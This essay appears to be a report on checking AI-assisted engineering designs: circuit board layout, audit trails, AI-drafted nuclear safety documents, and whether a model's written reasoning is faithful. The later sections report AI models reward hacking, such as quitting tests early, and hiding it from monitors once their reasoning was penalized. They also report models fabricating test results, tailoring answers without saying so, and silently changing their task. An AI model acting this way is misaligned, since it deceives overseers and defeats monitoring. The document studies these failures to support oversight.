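Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *RAC*, separate what the AI decides from what other programs work out more strictly. They tested their approach mainly on printed circuit boards. The AI agent states relations between parts, such as "capacitor C1 near chip U1", and may not specify coordinates. A layout program finds positions and wiring that satisfy all the relations, and an independent checker measures the finished board.

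Across nine language models and 98 tasks, 90.9% of the boards met every requirement. Only 23.2% did when the agents had to write the coordinates themselves, and letting them use Python for the geometry didn't help. When the agents passed on only the general requirements and let the layout program choose the relations, 74.0% of the boards met every requirement. The agents were evidently useful for deciding which parts belonged together, but poor at working out where to put them.

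This division makes a design easier to review. For one board, the agent submitted eight relations, which an engineer can read in a minute. The relations also preserve some of the designer's intent. After the researchers resized the boards or parts, reapplying the original relations gave a valid layout in 411 of 459 cases. Keeping, scaling or recalculating the positions without the relations succeeded in at most 301, even when they picked the best of the three results for each case. But "C1 near U1" doesn't explain why the capacitor should be near the chip, so the relations are only part of a rationale.

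The checker doesn't rely on the layout program's report of success. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues altered ten small finished logic circuits and attached to each a forged receipt stating that it had passed. The checker tried every combination of inputs and rejected all ten. It could do this because the requirements were completely explicit. The method doesn't cover requirements that can't be written as a yes-or-no test.

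### What an audit trail proves

A matching hash shows that a file in the wind turbine foundation's records hasn't changed since someone computed the hash. An outsider who runs the same version of the solver on the same input file should get the same result. If that result matches the figure in the report, the figure came from that calculation.

These proofs depend on who holds the records, because a developer who controls both the files and the manifest could replace a file and compute a new hash for it. A regulator can prevent this by taking a copy of the manifest when the design arrives. Yu and colleagues plan to deposit the files from the main runs publicly only when the paper is published, so for now outsiders have to ask the team for them.

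Repeating a calculation is also different from repeating the design process. Yu and colleagues describe replanning as deterministic, meaning that the same failure always leads to the same remedy, but they list as a limitation that random variation in the language model's output influences high-level replanning decisions. Both statements could be true if the list of remedies is fixed and the model has some freedom in choosing when to return to an earlier stage. In that case, two runs from the same request could produce different foundations.

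That randomness matters for the claim that the system can produce such designs reliably. Yu and colleagues recommend repeating the whole process with different random seeds for regulatory submissions, but their main results come from single solver runs. The randomness doesn't make the submitted foundation less sound, because reviewers can check its calculations regardless of how the system arrived at it.

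A record can also be perfect even though the program ran the wrong calculation. For the 6 m beam, the hashes would match and anyone could repeat the bending check, but the log would not include the reason the program had never checked buckling.

The foundation's analysis has a similar gap. Zwind doesn't resolve the local effects of breaking waves or of water slamming against the hull. Yu and colleagues write that these need wave basin tests or very computationally intensive flow simulations, and that claims about surviving typhoons need a full-scale prototype. Repeating the Zwind runs would give the same motions and forces but still leave out these local effects. A record of a program's runs can't establish whether the program is suitable for a given job, which is a matter for software qualification.

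A log can help reveal omissions if the reviewer has a separate list of what the system should have run. Standards for floating turbines prescribe combinations of wind, waves and operating conditions, so a reviewer could check the log against these and ask about any that are missing. As with the beam, this works only if the list is complete.

The reasons for a choice need their own record. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose storing approvals, exceptions and the reasons for them alongside the technical events. In their example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running and what instructions it had, as well as who approved its release and on what conditions. Many organizations keep this information in scattered logs and email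 threads, if they keep it at all.

For the foundation, such a record would include who chose the design sea conditions, who made steel count twice as much as fatigue life, and why. It would also name whoever approved each revision during the CCS review. A regulator could then question those people. The recorded reason might still not be the real reason for a choice, and this is harder to detect when a language model made the choice.

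## Nuclear safety documents drafted by AI

A nuclear regulator asks many more questions than the China Classification Society asked about the wind turbine foundation. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026), a plan for testing AI at Idaho National Laboratory, reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) spent over 250,000 staff hours and went through about two million pages to review an application from the reactor company NuScale. Laboratories and companies in the US now want language models to draft much of this paperwork. In three trials, models assembled text from existing documents very quickly, but none of the trials tested whether the result would satisfy a regulator.

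### What a safety analysis has to show

To get a licence, an operator must show that it understands and controls its plant's dangers. Guerra and Khlaaf studied AI in nuclear licensing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They list the questions behind the NRC's approach: what can go wrong, how likely it is, what the consequences are, and what performance the plant needs. The legal test is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety.

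For a burst coolant pipe, for example, the analysis would show which systems shut the reactor down, how hot the fuel gets, how much radioactive material escapes, and what dose reaches people outside. It would also cover a pump or valve failing at the same time. The written analysis is a kind of assurance case that rests on many calculations.

*From Data to Evidence*, by Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear, describes what reviewers look for in the text of a safety document. Every factual claim needs a source, each value must be the same throughout, and every required topic must be covered. If one chapter gives a reactor's power as 5 watts and another as 5.5, the NRC sends the applicant a formal request for additional information, which delays the licence. Reviewers also carry out audits.

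The US has two routes to reactor approval. The Department of Energy (DOE) authorizes experimental reactors at its own sites based on a "documented safety analysis". A commercial reactor needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which expects the material in a different form.

### One chapter for a hypothetical reactor

Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) report a case study in which an AI tool drafted the first chapter of a preliminary safety analysis. The chapter describes the plant and site and gives an overview of the safety case. The team assumed that a generic gas-cooled reactor would operate in DOME, an old containment building that Idaho National Laboratory has converted to house experimental reactors producing up to 20 MW of heat.

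The tool, a pre-release product from Microsoft, split the project's documents into passages and converted each passage into a list of numbers that represented its meaning. It then found the passages closest in meaning to a request, and a language model wrote the section from them. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The tool could also query a controlled engineering database of design requirements. Its language model was GPT-4o, from May 2024, because only the GPT-4 series was approved for use on the government cloud that hosted the tool.

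The team gave two newer models the same prompt for one section, on the plant's major structures, and scored the three drafts from 1 to 5.

| | Microsoft's tool with GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

The design document limits leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a set test pressure. Both newer models gave this figure, but Microsoft's tool gave 10,500, which appears in none of the sources. A building that leaked 8,000 cubic centimetres per second would exceed the real limit but pass if checked against the tool's figure.

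Claude's draft received full marks, but its description of the reactor shutdown system says the decision takes two out of four channels, then lists only three. The fourth may be somewhere else, or the design documents may be inconsistent. A regulator would probably ask about this, yet the case study presents the passage as an example of good technical detail. GPT-5.2 left out the shutdown system altogether and still scored 5 for factual correctness.

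The team also varied the retrieval settings in Microsoft's tool. The table shows what happened at the extremes.

| Setting | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each passage | Covered the reactor building in depth and neglected other structures | Repeated the reactor building section almost word for word |
| Overlap between passages | Didn't reliably reach the later structures | Repeated its opening near the end |
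| Passages allowed per document | Read like a standard template | Described more subsystems, but left a blank for the facility's name |
| Minimum relevance of a passage | Added plausible features with no clear source | Kept to the sources, but omitted the wind and snow loads |

These results are suggestive at best, because the tool's output varies between runs and the team mentions repeat runs for only one setting, the number of neighbouring passages. Still, the results show that a setting most reviewers would never see can affect whether a safety document contains unsupported statements.

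Nuclear safety analysts then reviewed the whole chapter. The chapter gave the reactor's power as 600 MW, thirty times the maximum DOME can host. It also described boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which are used in other kinds of reactor. The analysts found few numbers, unclear system boundaries, inconsistent references, and fragments of conversation between the AI agents that wrote the text.

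A newer language model would probably fix some of these faults, but others came from elsewhere in the system. The retrieval model couldn't read tables or images, and the feature for checking the whole document wasn't working. Some values, such as the shutdown margin, didn't exist yet because the reactor design was unfinished.

### Where the 50% saving comes from

The analysts estimated that starting from this draft would take about 50% less time than writing the document by hand. The case study reports no timings to support this. The estimate is also based on a descriptive chapter, whereas the hazard and accident analyses take more engineering judgment. Sinha Roy and colleagues nevertheless call the reduction "demonstrated" and apply it to safety analyses in general.

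The trial plan projects a similar reduction, "as much as 50%", for both drafting and regulatory review. The case study didn't measure review time.

The plan also proposed a harder test, in which independent experts would compare the AI's draft with the approved safety analysis for DOME, and DOE staff would then conduct a mock review using their real acceptance criteria. But the team used a new template for which no approved example existed, so it couldn't compare the two documents section by section. The case study doesn't report a mock review either.

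### A 208-page draft in one day

In a second test, Everstar's Gordian tool converted a DOE safety analysis for the same generic reactor into the form of an NRC licence application. The Department of Energy (2026) reports that the tool produced 208 pages in one day, work that usually takes a team four to six weeks. The tool also listed missing or incomplete information.

That list may be the most useful part of the output, because an applicant can act on it before the regulator asks. But a tool that compares a document with a template can find an empty section more easily than a hazard that nobody considered.

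Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) adds that the draft was for chapter 5 of an application, and that human experts had written the safety analyses it drew on. Experts also wrote the instructions for each step, including a rule that the tool must cite its sources. The comparison of one day with several weeks doesn't include the time experts spent on this work or the time spent reviewing the draft.

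One expert who reviewed the output considered it consistent with a "Revision 0" (first issue) document. The tool had trouble distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges. Suppose a coolant normally runs at 500–600°C and must never exceed 750°C. If a draft gives 750°C as the top of the normal range, operators could run the plant with no margin. The number would still come from the source, and a citation would lead to the right document.

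DOE describes Gordian's output as "computed and verified, not inferred". It is hard to square that with confusion over safety limits.

### Fifty-three sections and 201 gaps

Mandelli and colleagues built a system that treats the applicant's documents, not the language model, as the authority. They tried it on the safety analysis report for a small research reactor at Idaho State University, using about 140 documents. The model drafted 47 of the report's 53 sections in about 90 minutes. The other six covered systems the reactor doesn't have.

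Each passage is tagged with its document, page and section, and the model has to cite a passage for every factual claim. If it can't find evidence for a required topic, it has to insert a marker. The first draft contained 201 markers across 28 sections. Mandelli and colleagues see them as a success, since an author working by hand might have glossed over the gaps. A team can assign each marker to someone who knows where to find the missing information.

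The system also looks for sentences without support. It converts each sentence s and each retrieved passage e into a list of numbers and flags the sentence if

max cos(s, e) < 0.30

The cosine is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A person reviews the flagged sentences, and a second language model can assess them too.

This test measures whether the evidence is about the same subject as the sentence, which is weaker than showing that the evidence supports it. "The fuel is highly enriched uranium" and "the fuel is low-enriched uranium" would almost certainly score as very similar. The draft described the fuel as highly enriched when the reactor uses low-enriched uranium. The system had retrieved general NRC guidance about other types of reactor, so the wrong sentence may have closely matched its source.

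Another section left out the fuel's unusual composition, uranium oxide in polyethylene. A separate scan found three values that differed between chapters, including the reactor's power. The team changed the instructions, redrafted nine sections, and then counted no unsupported claims. The team doesn't report how many sentences the similarity test flagged or how many false ones it missed, so readers can't tell how much a reviewer could rely on the test.

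### What a citation establishes

A citation after every sentence does not establish that someone has checked the safety analysis, though a reader may assume it does. The leakage limit shows why this assumption is unsafe.

| What needs checking | For the leakage limit | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The citation exists | The cited document and page are real | A program looks them up |
| The citation supports the sentence | The page gives 5,500, for this building and at this pressure | A person or program compares the sentence with the page |
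| The analysis satisfies the requirement | Leakage of 5,500 keeps the dose outside within its limit in the accidents that matter | Engineers assess the accidents, assumptions and calculations |

The research-reactor system does well on the first check because every passage has its own record. The fuel error shows that the second check can go wrong even when the source is genuine, because a statement that is true of one reactor can be false of another.

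Looking up sources cannot settle the third check. If the accident analysis assumed that a valve would close in five seconds but it takes twenty, the radiation dose could be too high even if every sentence in the report matches its source.

### The regulator's position

After a 2024 assessment of its regulations and more than 500 guides, the NRC concluded that its existing rules are generally sufficient for AI, though some areas may need clarification or guidance (*How the NRC is Preparing for SI Technologies in the Nuclear Industry*, updated November 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order introduced in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" (NRC, *Super Intelligence*). An NRC official said that it gets "a little more nuanced" when the agency has to verify that an AI system is explainable (Nextgov, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine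 more nuanced requirements for AI*, 2025).

A new rule, described in *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026), matters more directly for conversions like Everstar's. It lets applicants support a commercial application with analyses and test data from government demonstration reactors. Applicants must still meet every requirement and identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. For example, an AI tool could transfer a DOE analysis without error but fail to mention that the new site has stronger earthquakes.

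The NRC also uses AI. *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (Flanders) lists reviews of licence renewals, power increases at existing plants, and further reactors of an advanced design among the agency's current or developing uses. In March 2026 most of its projects were still pilots, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). Staff also had an internal chatbot, SimplifAI, which uses NRC documents to answer questions and is not meant to replace experts. By June the agency's deputy chief AI officer was crediting AI with shorter reviews, according to Graham's *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (2026). Shorter reviews are welcome if the NRC still finds the same problems, but review times alone can't show whether it does.

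### Objections to AI in licensing

Guerra and Khlaaf think that proponents of AI drafting misunderstand what licensing is for. The documents are meant to ensure that the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks. Engineers who work out how a pipe could burst may discover that two safety systems depend on the same power supply, and then change the design. If the company buys a finished draft instead, its engineers might never discuss the problem.

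The Idaho trial partly supports this objection. Sinha Roy and colleagues count it as an advantage that the team that produced the draft was not made up of nuclear safety specialists. Guerra and Khlaaf point out that nuclear licensing work requires suitably qualified and experienced people. The company loses little understanding if specialists do the analysis and a model only writes it up, but it could lose a great deal if the model also chooses which accidents to consider.

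Guerra and Khlaaf's second objection is that a model can write convincing text with subtle errors and omissions. DOE answers that "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". Guerra and Khlaaf reply that people tend to trust automated output, and that a review careful enough to overcome this could take longer than writing the document. They cite an early-2025 study in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI, and the NASA review in which Graydon and Lehman warned that automation could set the human supervisor up to fail.

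The programming study is old by the standards of AI, and so is a test they cite in which GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly. They contrast this result with the 95–99% reliability expected of nuclear systems. But the models answered from memory, while the drafting tools work from documents. The reliability of a safety system is also a different quantity from the accuracy of written statements.

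The concern about reviewers holds whatever those figures are. The Idaho analysts caught a 600 MW reactor in a 20 MW building, an error an expert could hardly miss. Better models will make fewer obvious mistakes, so the remaining errors will be harder to spot, and reviewers will have less reason to expect them. None of the three trials planted errors in a draft to see how many the reviewers would find, so the promised expert review of every draft remains untested.

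The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* goes further and calls for a ban. The trials don't justify banning every use. A tool that finds two different values for a reactor's power in a report makes that report safer, whoever wrote it. The case is much stronger for keeping AI from deciding which accidents a safety analysis may leave out, at least until someone has tested how well it does this.

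### When AI writes and reviews

Applicants and regulators may both soon use AI in licence applications. DOE plans an agent that will compare AI-written drafts with NRC guidance before an applicant submits them. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) proposes AI agents as intermediaries between the applicant and the NRC. Dave's team analysed more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications and found that 95% of the interactions raised no issue that blocked progress. The agents would handle routine exchanges, and formal requests would follow a separate path.

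Dave projects a cost of $28 million and a timeline of 15 months, compared with $500 million and seven years for NuScale. That timeline would be 82% shorter, but his conclusions give 65%, and the slides don't explain the difference. The 95% figure also needs care because most of the safety value of a review may lie in the other 5%, and a reviewer can't always tell in advance which routine question will expose a serious problem.

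Two AI systems can also make the same mistake. Microsoft's drafting tool and the NRC's chatbot both use OpenAI models, and Gordian had access to the NRC's public document database. If a draft contains 20 errors, an independent reviewer who finds 90% of them leaves 2. If a reviewing model misses 10 of the errors because it would make them itself, and finds 90% of the other 10, it leaves 11.

Applicants might also revise a draft until the reviewing agent flags no more problems, as a designer could with a building checker. The regulator's own check would then provide little extra assurance, because the document would already have passed a similar one.

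A regulator can reduce these risks by using a different model from the applicant's. Its reviewers, human or AI, can also list the accidents they expect before reading the application. Otherwise, they may overlook an accident that the application omits.

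## Whether the written reasoning shows how the design was reached

An applicant can revise a safety document until a reviewing agent stops objecting to it, and a developer can do much the same in training by penalizing a model when its written reasoning looks bad. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident. A penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's reasoning, and the model kept taking shortcuts but became less open about them.

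Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that did not produce a production model. It tracked shortcuts, which are ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly, as when a program recognizes the tests it will face and returns the expected answers. During training, features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, while words about shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model's use of words about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

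The 61% is a fall in words, and the number of shortcuts that the model mentioned probably fell much less. Suppose that shortcuts increased by the same 26% as the features that suggest them. For every 100 at the start there would be 126 at the end:

Unmentioned: 100 × 0.112 ≈ 11 at the start, 126 × 0.364 ≈ 46 at the end

Mentioned: 89 at the start, 80 at the end

Someone who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that the model had improved a great deal, even though reading all the reasoning would still have revealed most of the shortcuts.

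A firm could easily repeat this mistake with design rationales. Suppose it trains a model to design beams, and an LLM judge deducts points whenever a rationale admits to an unchecked clause. For the 6 m beam, the model could avoid the deduction by checking the beam for buckling, but it would be less work to leave out the sentence "I have not confirmed that the slab restrains the flange". After enough training, a reviewer would learn less from a rationale that admits no gaps than before. For this reason, Google avoids penalizing what its models write in their reasoning. The firm could do the same by scoring the design with independent checks and leaving the model's written reasoning out of the score.

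### Earlier experiments

OpenAI researchers had deliberately tried such a penalty. In *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, they had one language model monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. One trick was to quit the tests early so that they appeared to pass. The monitor caught 60% of these cases from the programming model's actions alone and 95% when it could also read the reasoning, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). The researchers then penalized reasoning that revealed cheating. The model cheated less often but didn't stop, and it no longer wrote about cheating in its reasoning. The penalty is still tempting because light use of it produced more capable and better-behaved models.

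Findings on whether training damages a model's chain of thought (its step-by-step written reasoning) have been inconsistent, according to *predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought*. Training can cause this damage even when it is not aimed at talk of cheating in the reasoning. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a common penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour led models to cheat while their reasoning described solving the problem properly.

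Other researchers test faithfulness by planting a hint to the answer in the question. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), when Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, it acknowledged using the hint only about one time in four. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) tested models without hints, by asking "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" separately. Models sometimes answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. Production models did this at rates of up to 13%, but the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was only 0.04% when it reasoned first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore did badly on the first test and almost perfectly on the second, so a single "faithfulness score" for a model means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

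### The argument that it doesn't matter

An engineer could accept all of this and still see no reason to worry about it when checking a design. The argument runs:

1. Whether a design conforms depends only on the design and the standard.
2. A justification that someone has checked establishes that the design conforms, wherever the justification came from.
3. So it doesn't matter how the AI system really reached the design.

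A beam that passes a reviewer's full check conforms to the standard, however the system chose it. Mathematicians likewise accept a valid proof even if its author guessed the theorem first and found the steps afterwards.

The first premise holds for most clauses about beams and valves, but some requirements concern how people did the work. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) gives examples from drug manufacturing. When something goes wrong in production, European rules require the company to investigate and determine the root cause, and the person who investigates can't also approve the remedy. If a language model wrote a report that named the right cause but nobody had investigated, the company would still have broken the rule.

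The second premise is safe for arithmetic and for clauses that a solver can apply, but it becomes doubtful where the reviewer has to accept part of the rationale without checking it.

Rombach and colleagues use the requirement that a corrective action "addresses the root cause" as an example of a useful condition that formal methods can't check. The requirement that a beam in a salty harbour have "adequate" durability is similar. If the rationale argues that a coating is adequate because the splash zone ends two metres below the beam, the reviewer can look at the drawings and judge the argument without knowing how the system arrived at it. But if it argues that the coating is adequate "in view of experience with comparable structures", the reviewer is relying on the system to have compared them. The reviewer can try to find out whether it did, but it is more useful to ask for the list of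 structures and judge them independently.

An AI system can also give good reasons while answering a different question from the one the engineer asked. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stay faithful to a source. In 65.1% of Claude's reasoning traces on one kind of source, Claude argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. The reasoning looked responsible, and a reader would have needed the original instruction to see that Claude had changed the task. An AI system that considers a clause outdated could similarly check a design against a rule it prefers. A reviewer should therefore have the instructions as well as the rationale.

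A rationale can mislead through its choice of inputs even when every input is true. Suppose a foundation exerts 200 kPa on the soil, and tests at three points on the site give permissible pressures of 150, 180 and 240 kPa. A rationale that cites only the last test gives a ratio of 200 / 240 = 0.83, and the foundation passes. With the lowest value, the ratio is 1.33 and the foundation fails. A checker that received only the rationale would find nothing wrong, because the other two tests are missing from it.

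The system may have picked the convenient test because an email in the project folder mentioned that the client wanted a small foundation. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of influence, using political, ethical and similar preferences instead of engineering ones. They gave 15 open-weight models 5,000 prompts that contained signs of what someone preferred, either in the user's message or in a document that the model received through a tool, such as an email chain. For each answer that matched the preference, an LLM judge decided whether the model had written that it was tailoring its answer.

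The main measure is the unverbalized adoption rate, UAR:

UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR)

CFR is the share of answers that follow the preference, and VCR is the share of those in which the reasoning records the decision to follow it. If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those record the decision, UAR is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

UAR was 0.03 to 0.21 higher for all 15 models when the preference came through a tool, even though the wording was identical. Stating the preference outright, instead of leaving the model to infer it from raw documents, usually lowered UAR. The rates probably overstate hidden influence, because each question had two sides and a model could have picked the preferred one for unrelated reasons in some of the unrecorded cases. They are still a bad sign for design work, where an AI agent gets most of its information from files.

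Asking for better disclosure didn't reliably help. When Gema and colleagues told the models to cite the source of every relevant piece of information, the disclosure gap between tools and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning didn't close the gap either.

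Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Luna look for tailored answers from the largest model in each of the eight families. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving it the reasoning as well as the answer raised the score by at most 0.019, and made no detectable difference when the preference came through a tool. A firm that wants to catch selective use of soil tests would do better to get all the test results from the laboratory and compare them with the rationale.

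A rationale may describe alternatives that the system says it considered, such as "We compared a deeper section and rejected it because of the headroom." An engineer can check whether a deeper section would leave too little headroom. But even the system's full reasoning may not establish whether the system compared the two sections or rejected the deeper one for that reason.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much individual steps affect a model's answer. They cut the reasoning off at a given step, had the model finish it 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. A step's importance is the change it makes to that share:

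A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A reasoning step's effect can be measured by comparing the share of completions that reach the original answer before and after the step is added. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and later "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". The first remark changed nothing. The second led the model to a sign error and raised the share from about 52% to 94%. A reader could not have told from the wording which remark mattered.

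(With 50 completions, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a small change at one step could be noise. Du and colleagues look for lasting shifts across many steps and count only those that very probably exceed 10 points.)

Language models that read the reasoning identified the important steps somewhat better than a simple baseline, but much less well than the data allowed. A model trained to identify these steps did reasonably well when the final answer was wrong but poorly when it was right. This is a problem for design review, because most rationales that reach a reviewer accompany designs that seem to work.

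The outcome was often likely before the model began reasoning. Du and colleagues counted the responses in which the correct answer was more likely than not at every step. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, these made up 24% of responses in its ordinary mode and 61% in its "thinking" mode, which produces much longer reasoning. Most of the benefit of thinking mode came from these responses, and little came from responses that recovered partway through. The experiments used mathematics problems and models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to a large model that designs buildings.

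A similar test for the beam would cut the reasoning just before the comparison of sections and have the system continue from there 50 times. If it chose the same section in 49 of the 50 continuations, the comparison had almost no influence on the choice. The comparison could still be correct. Experienced engineers often know roughly which section they will use before they compare it with others, and nobody rejects their designs for that. But the comparison wouldn't be evidence that the system searched widely.

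So the argument works for the parts of a rationale that a reviewer has fully checked. For the rest, the reviewer can often replace a claim about the system's thinking with one about the design or the evidence, and check that instead. This doesn't cover requirements about how the design work is done, or any trust the reviewer places in the next design because this one seemed well reasoned.

### Three questions from an auditor

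An auditor may have to ask how the work itself was done. Rombach and colleagues, from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, consider systems in which a formal process model controls the order of the work and a language model carries out individual steps. They call this combination of neural networks and explicit rules "neuro-symbolic".

In their example, a contaminated raw material arrives at a drug factory. Under the process model, the next step is to classify how serious the problem is. A program then gives the language model the description, the relevant procedures and records of past cases, and allows three answers: minor, major or critical. "Critical" triggers a mandatory notification to the regulator. The program checks the answer against these rules and either moves the case on or has the language model try again.

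| The auditor's question | Answer in the example | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the system take this step now? | The process had reached the classification stage | The process model's record |
| What evidence did it weigh, and how did it reach its judgment? | The model's reasons for choosing "minor" | The language model's own account |
| Did the result meet the formal constraints? | "Minor" is a permitted answer and needs no notification | The program's validation record |

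The questions about the step and the constraints can be answered from the symbolic trace, because the program that chose the step also recorded it, along with the rule it applied. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the general requirement that reasoning steps be a by-product of the computation. An explanation produced afterwards can differ from what the system did, a problem the survey calls the fidelity gap.

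The question about evidence has no such guarantee. Suppose the contamination is critical and the model wrongly returns "minor". The program accepts this because "minor" is one of the three permitted answers. The notification rule applies only to critical cases, so it isn't triggered. An auditor would see no fault in the record, even though the regulator should have been notified. Rombach and colleagues accept that their approach can't guarantee correct judgments, and propose sending cases to a person when the model's confidence is low. That helps only if the model is less confident when it's wrong. Their paper is a research agenda, and they have yet to show that the approach is practical.

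Writing a trace in formal notation doesn't make it faithful. VeriCoT's formulas are translated from finished prose and played no part in producing the conclusion, so they are no more faithful than the prose. But in the circuit board system described earlier, the layout program used the agent's relations to place the parts, so the relations explain why each part is where it is.

An audit trail can show which files the system opened, and a soil test that it never opened can't have influenced the design. The record should come from the software that opened the files, since an agent can report work that it never did, as the fabricated test results in Nidus showed. But the record doesn't show whether or how the system used the files it opened.

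### Looking inside the network

Researchers are trying to answer the remaining question by examining the network's internal calculations. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called VERITAS. A language model processes each word through a series of layers. VERITAS estimates how the numbers in each layer would affect the output and turns the result into a rough description, in words, of the ideas active at that point. The researchers trained a classifier on these descriptions to detect where the written reasoning becomes unfaithful to the model's calculations, and found that the method could generalize to other datasets and types of model.

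For a beam, a tool of this kind might show that one steel section was already prominent inside the network before the model wrote its comparison of three. That would give a reviewer a reason to check the comparison more closely. Using the tool might also be quicker than running 50 continuations from every step.

A detector's result wouldn't yet be proof. To measure how well a detector works, researchers need examples in which they know how the model really reached its answer, and they seldom have them. According to *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), there is no gold standard without that knowledge, and existing measures are only proxies. Some measures change the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Others remove the knowledge behind a step from the model itself. *Enhancing Understanding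 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds that these two kinds of measure are related but asymmetric when researchers train a model to do better on one of them. It also warns that the known cases used for validation are tied to particular tasks. A detector that works on planted hints could therefore fail on soil reports.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) judged explanations by whether they help predict what a model will do when its input changes. Interpretability tools, which are meant to reveal what happens inside a network, did not improve these predictions, including for Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on. The result covers particular tools and a fairly small model, but any tool should pass this sort of test before a regulator relies on it.

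Engineers can run such a test without seeing inside the network. If the rationale lists limited headroom as the reason for not using a deeper beam, they can raise the ceiling by half a metre and request the design again. If the new design still doesn't use the deeper beam, headroom probably wasn't the main reason. They should run both versions several times because the output varies between runs.

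Formal proof is further off. Guo and colleagues describe tools that can prove a property of a neural network for every possible input, for example that an aircraft's collision avoidance system always orders a turn when another aircraft comes too close. The computation required grows exponentially with the size of the network, so these methods can't handle a modern language model without drastic simplification.

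### Reasoning that customers can't read

Most of these tests require access that a design firm may not have. Some AI companies show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, and others show none. Summarizing can also remove important information. If the model wrote "the lower soil test would fail, so use the other one" and the summary became "selected a representative soil test", a reviewer would see nothing odd. Du and colleagues' method of measuring a step's importance requires the full text and a model that can continue from the middle of it. VERITAS also requires the network's internal numbers. A firm can get all of this by running an open-weight model itself, but that model will be some months behind the best.

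A provider can have fair reasons for withholding the written reasoning, such as preventing competitors from training on it. Withholding it can also protect it from the kind of pressure that spoiled Google's training run, since a company that publishes all the reasoning has an incentive to make it look good. For a safety-critical design, a reasonable compromise would be for the provider to keep the full reasoning unaltered and release it to an investigator after a failure. The firm would have to arrange this in advance, because it can't recover text the provider has deleted.

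Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a September report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps. A network with recurrent depth passes its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next word, so more of its work leaves no text to read, summarize or store. If the firm switched to such a model, an approval that depended on reading the model's reasoning would lose its basis, while one based on the drawings, the soil tests and a separate calculation would not.

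## Rules for qualifying design software and for signing a design

A separate calculation also comes from software, so a reviewer needs a reason to trust that software. Aviation and the car industry have long had rules that require more evidence about a tool when its errors could do more harm and when nothing else is likely to catch them. Building designers generally have no comparable rules for their software, and the law relies instead on a licensed engineer to take responsibility for the design.

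### Tool qualification in aviation

Developers of aircraft software usually follow DO-178C, a standard from the US aviation standards body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognizes it as an acceptable way, but not the only way, to meet the airworthiness regulations. The standard's requirements grow stricter from level D, for software whose failure would have minor effects, to level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

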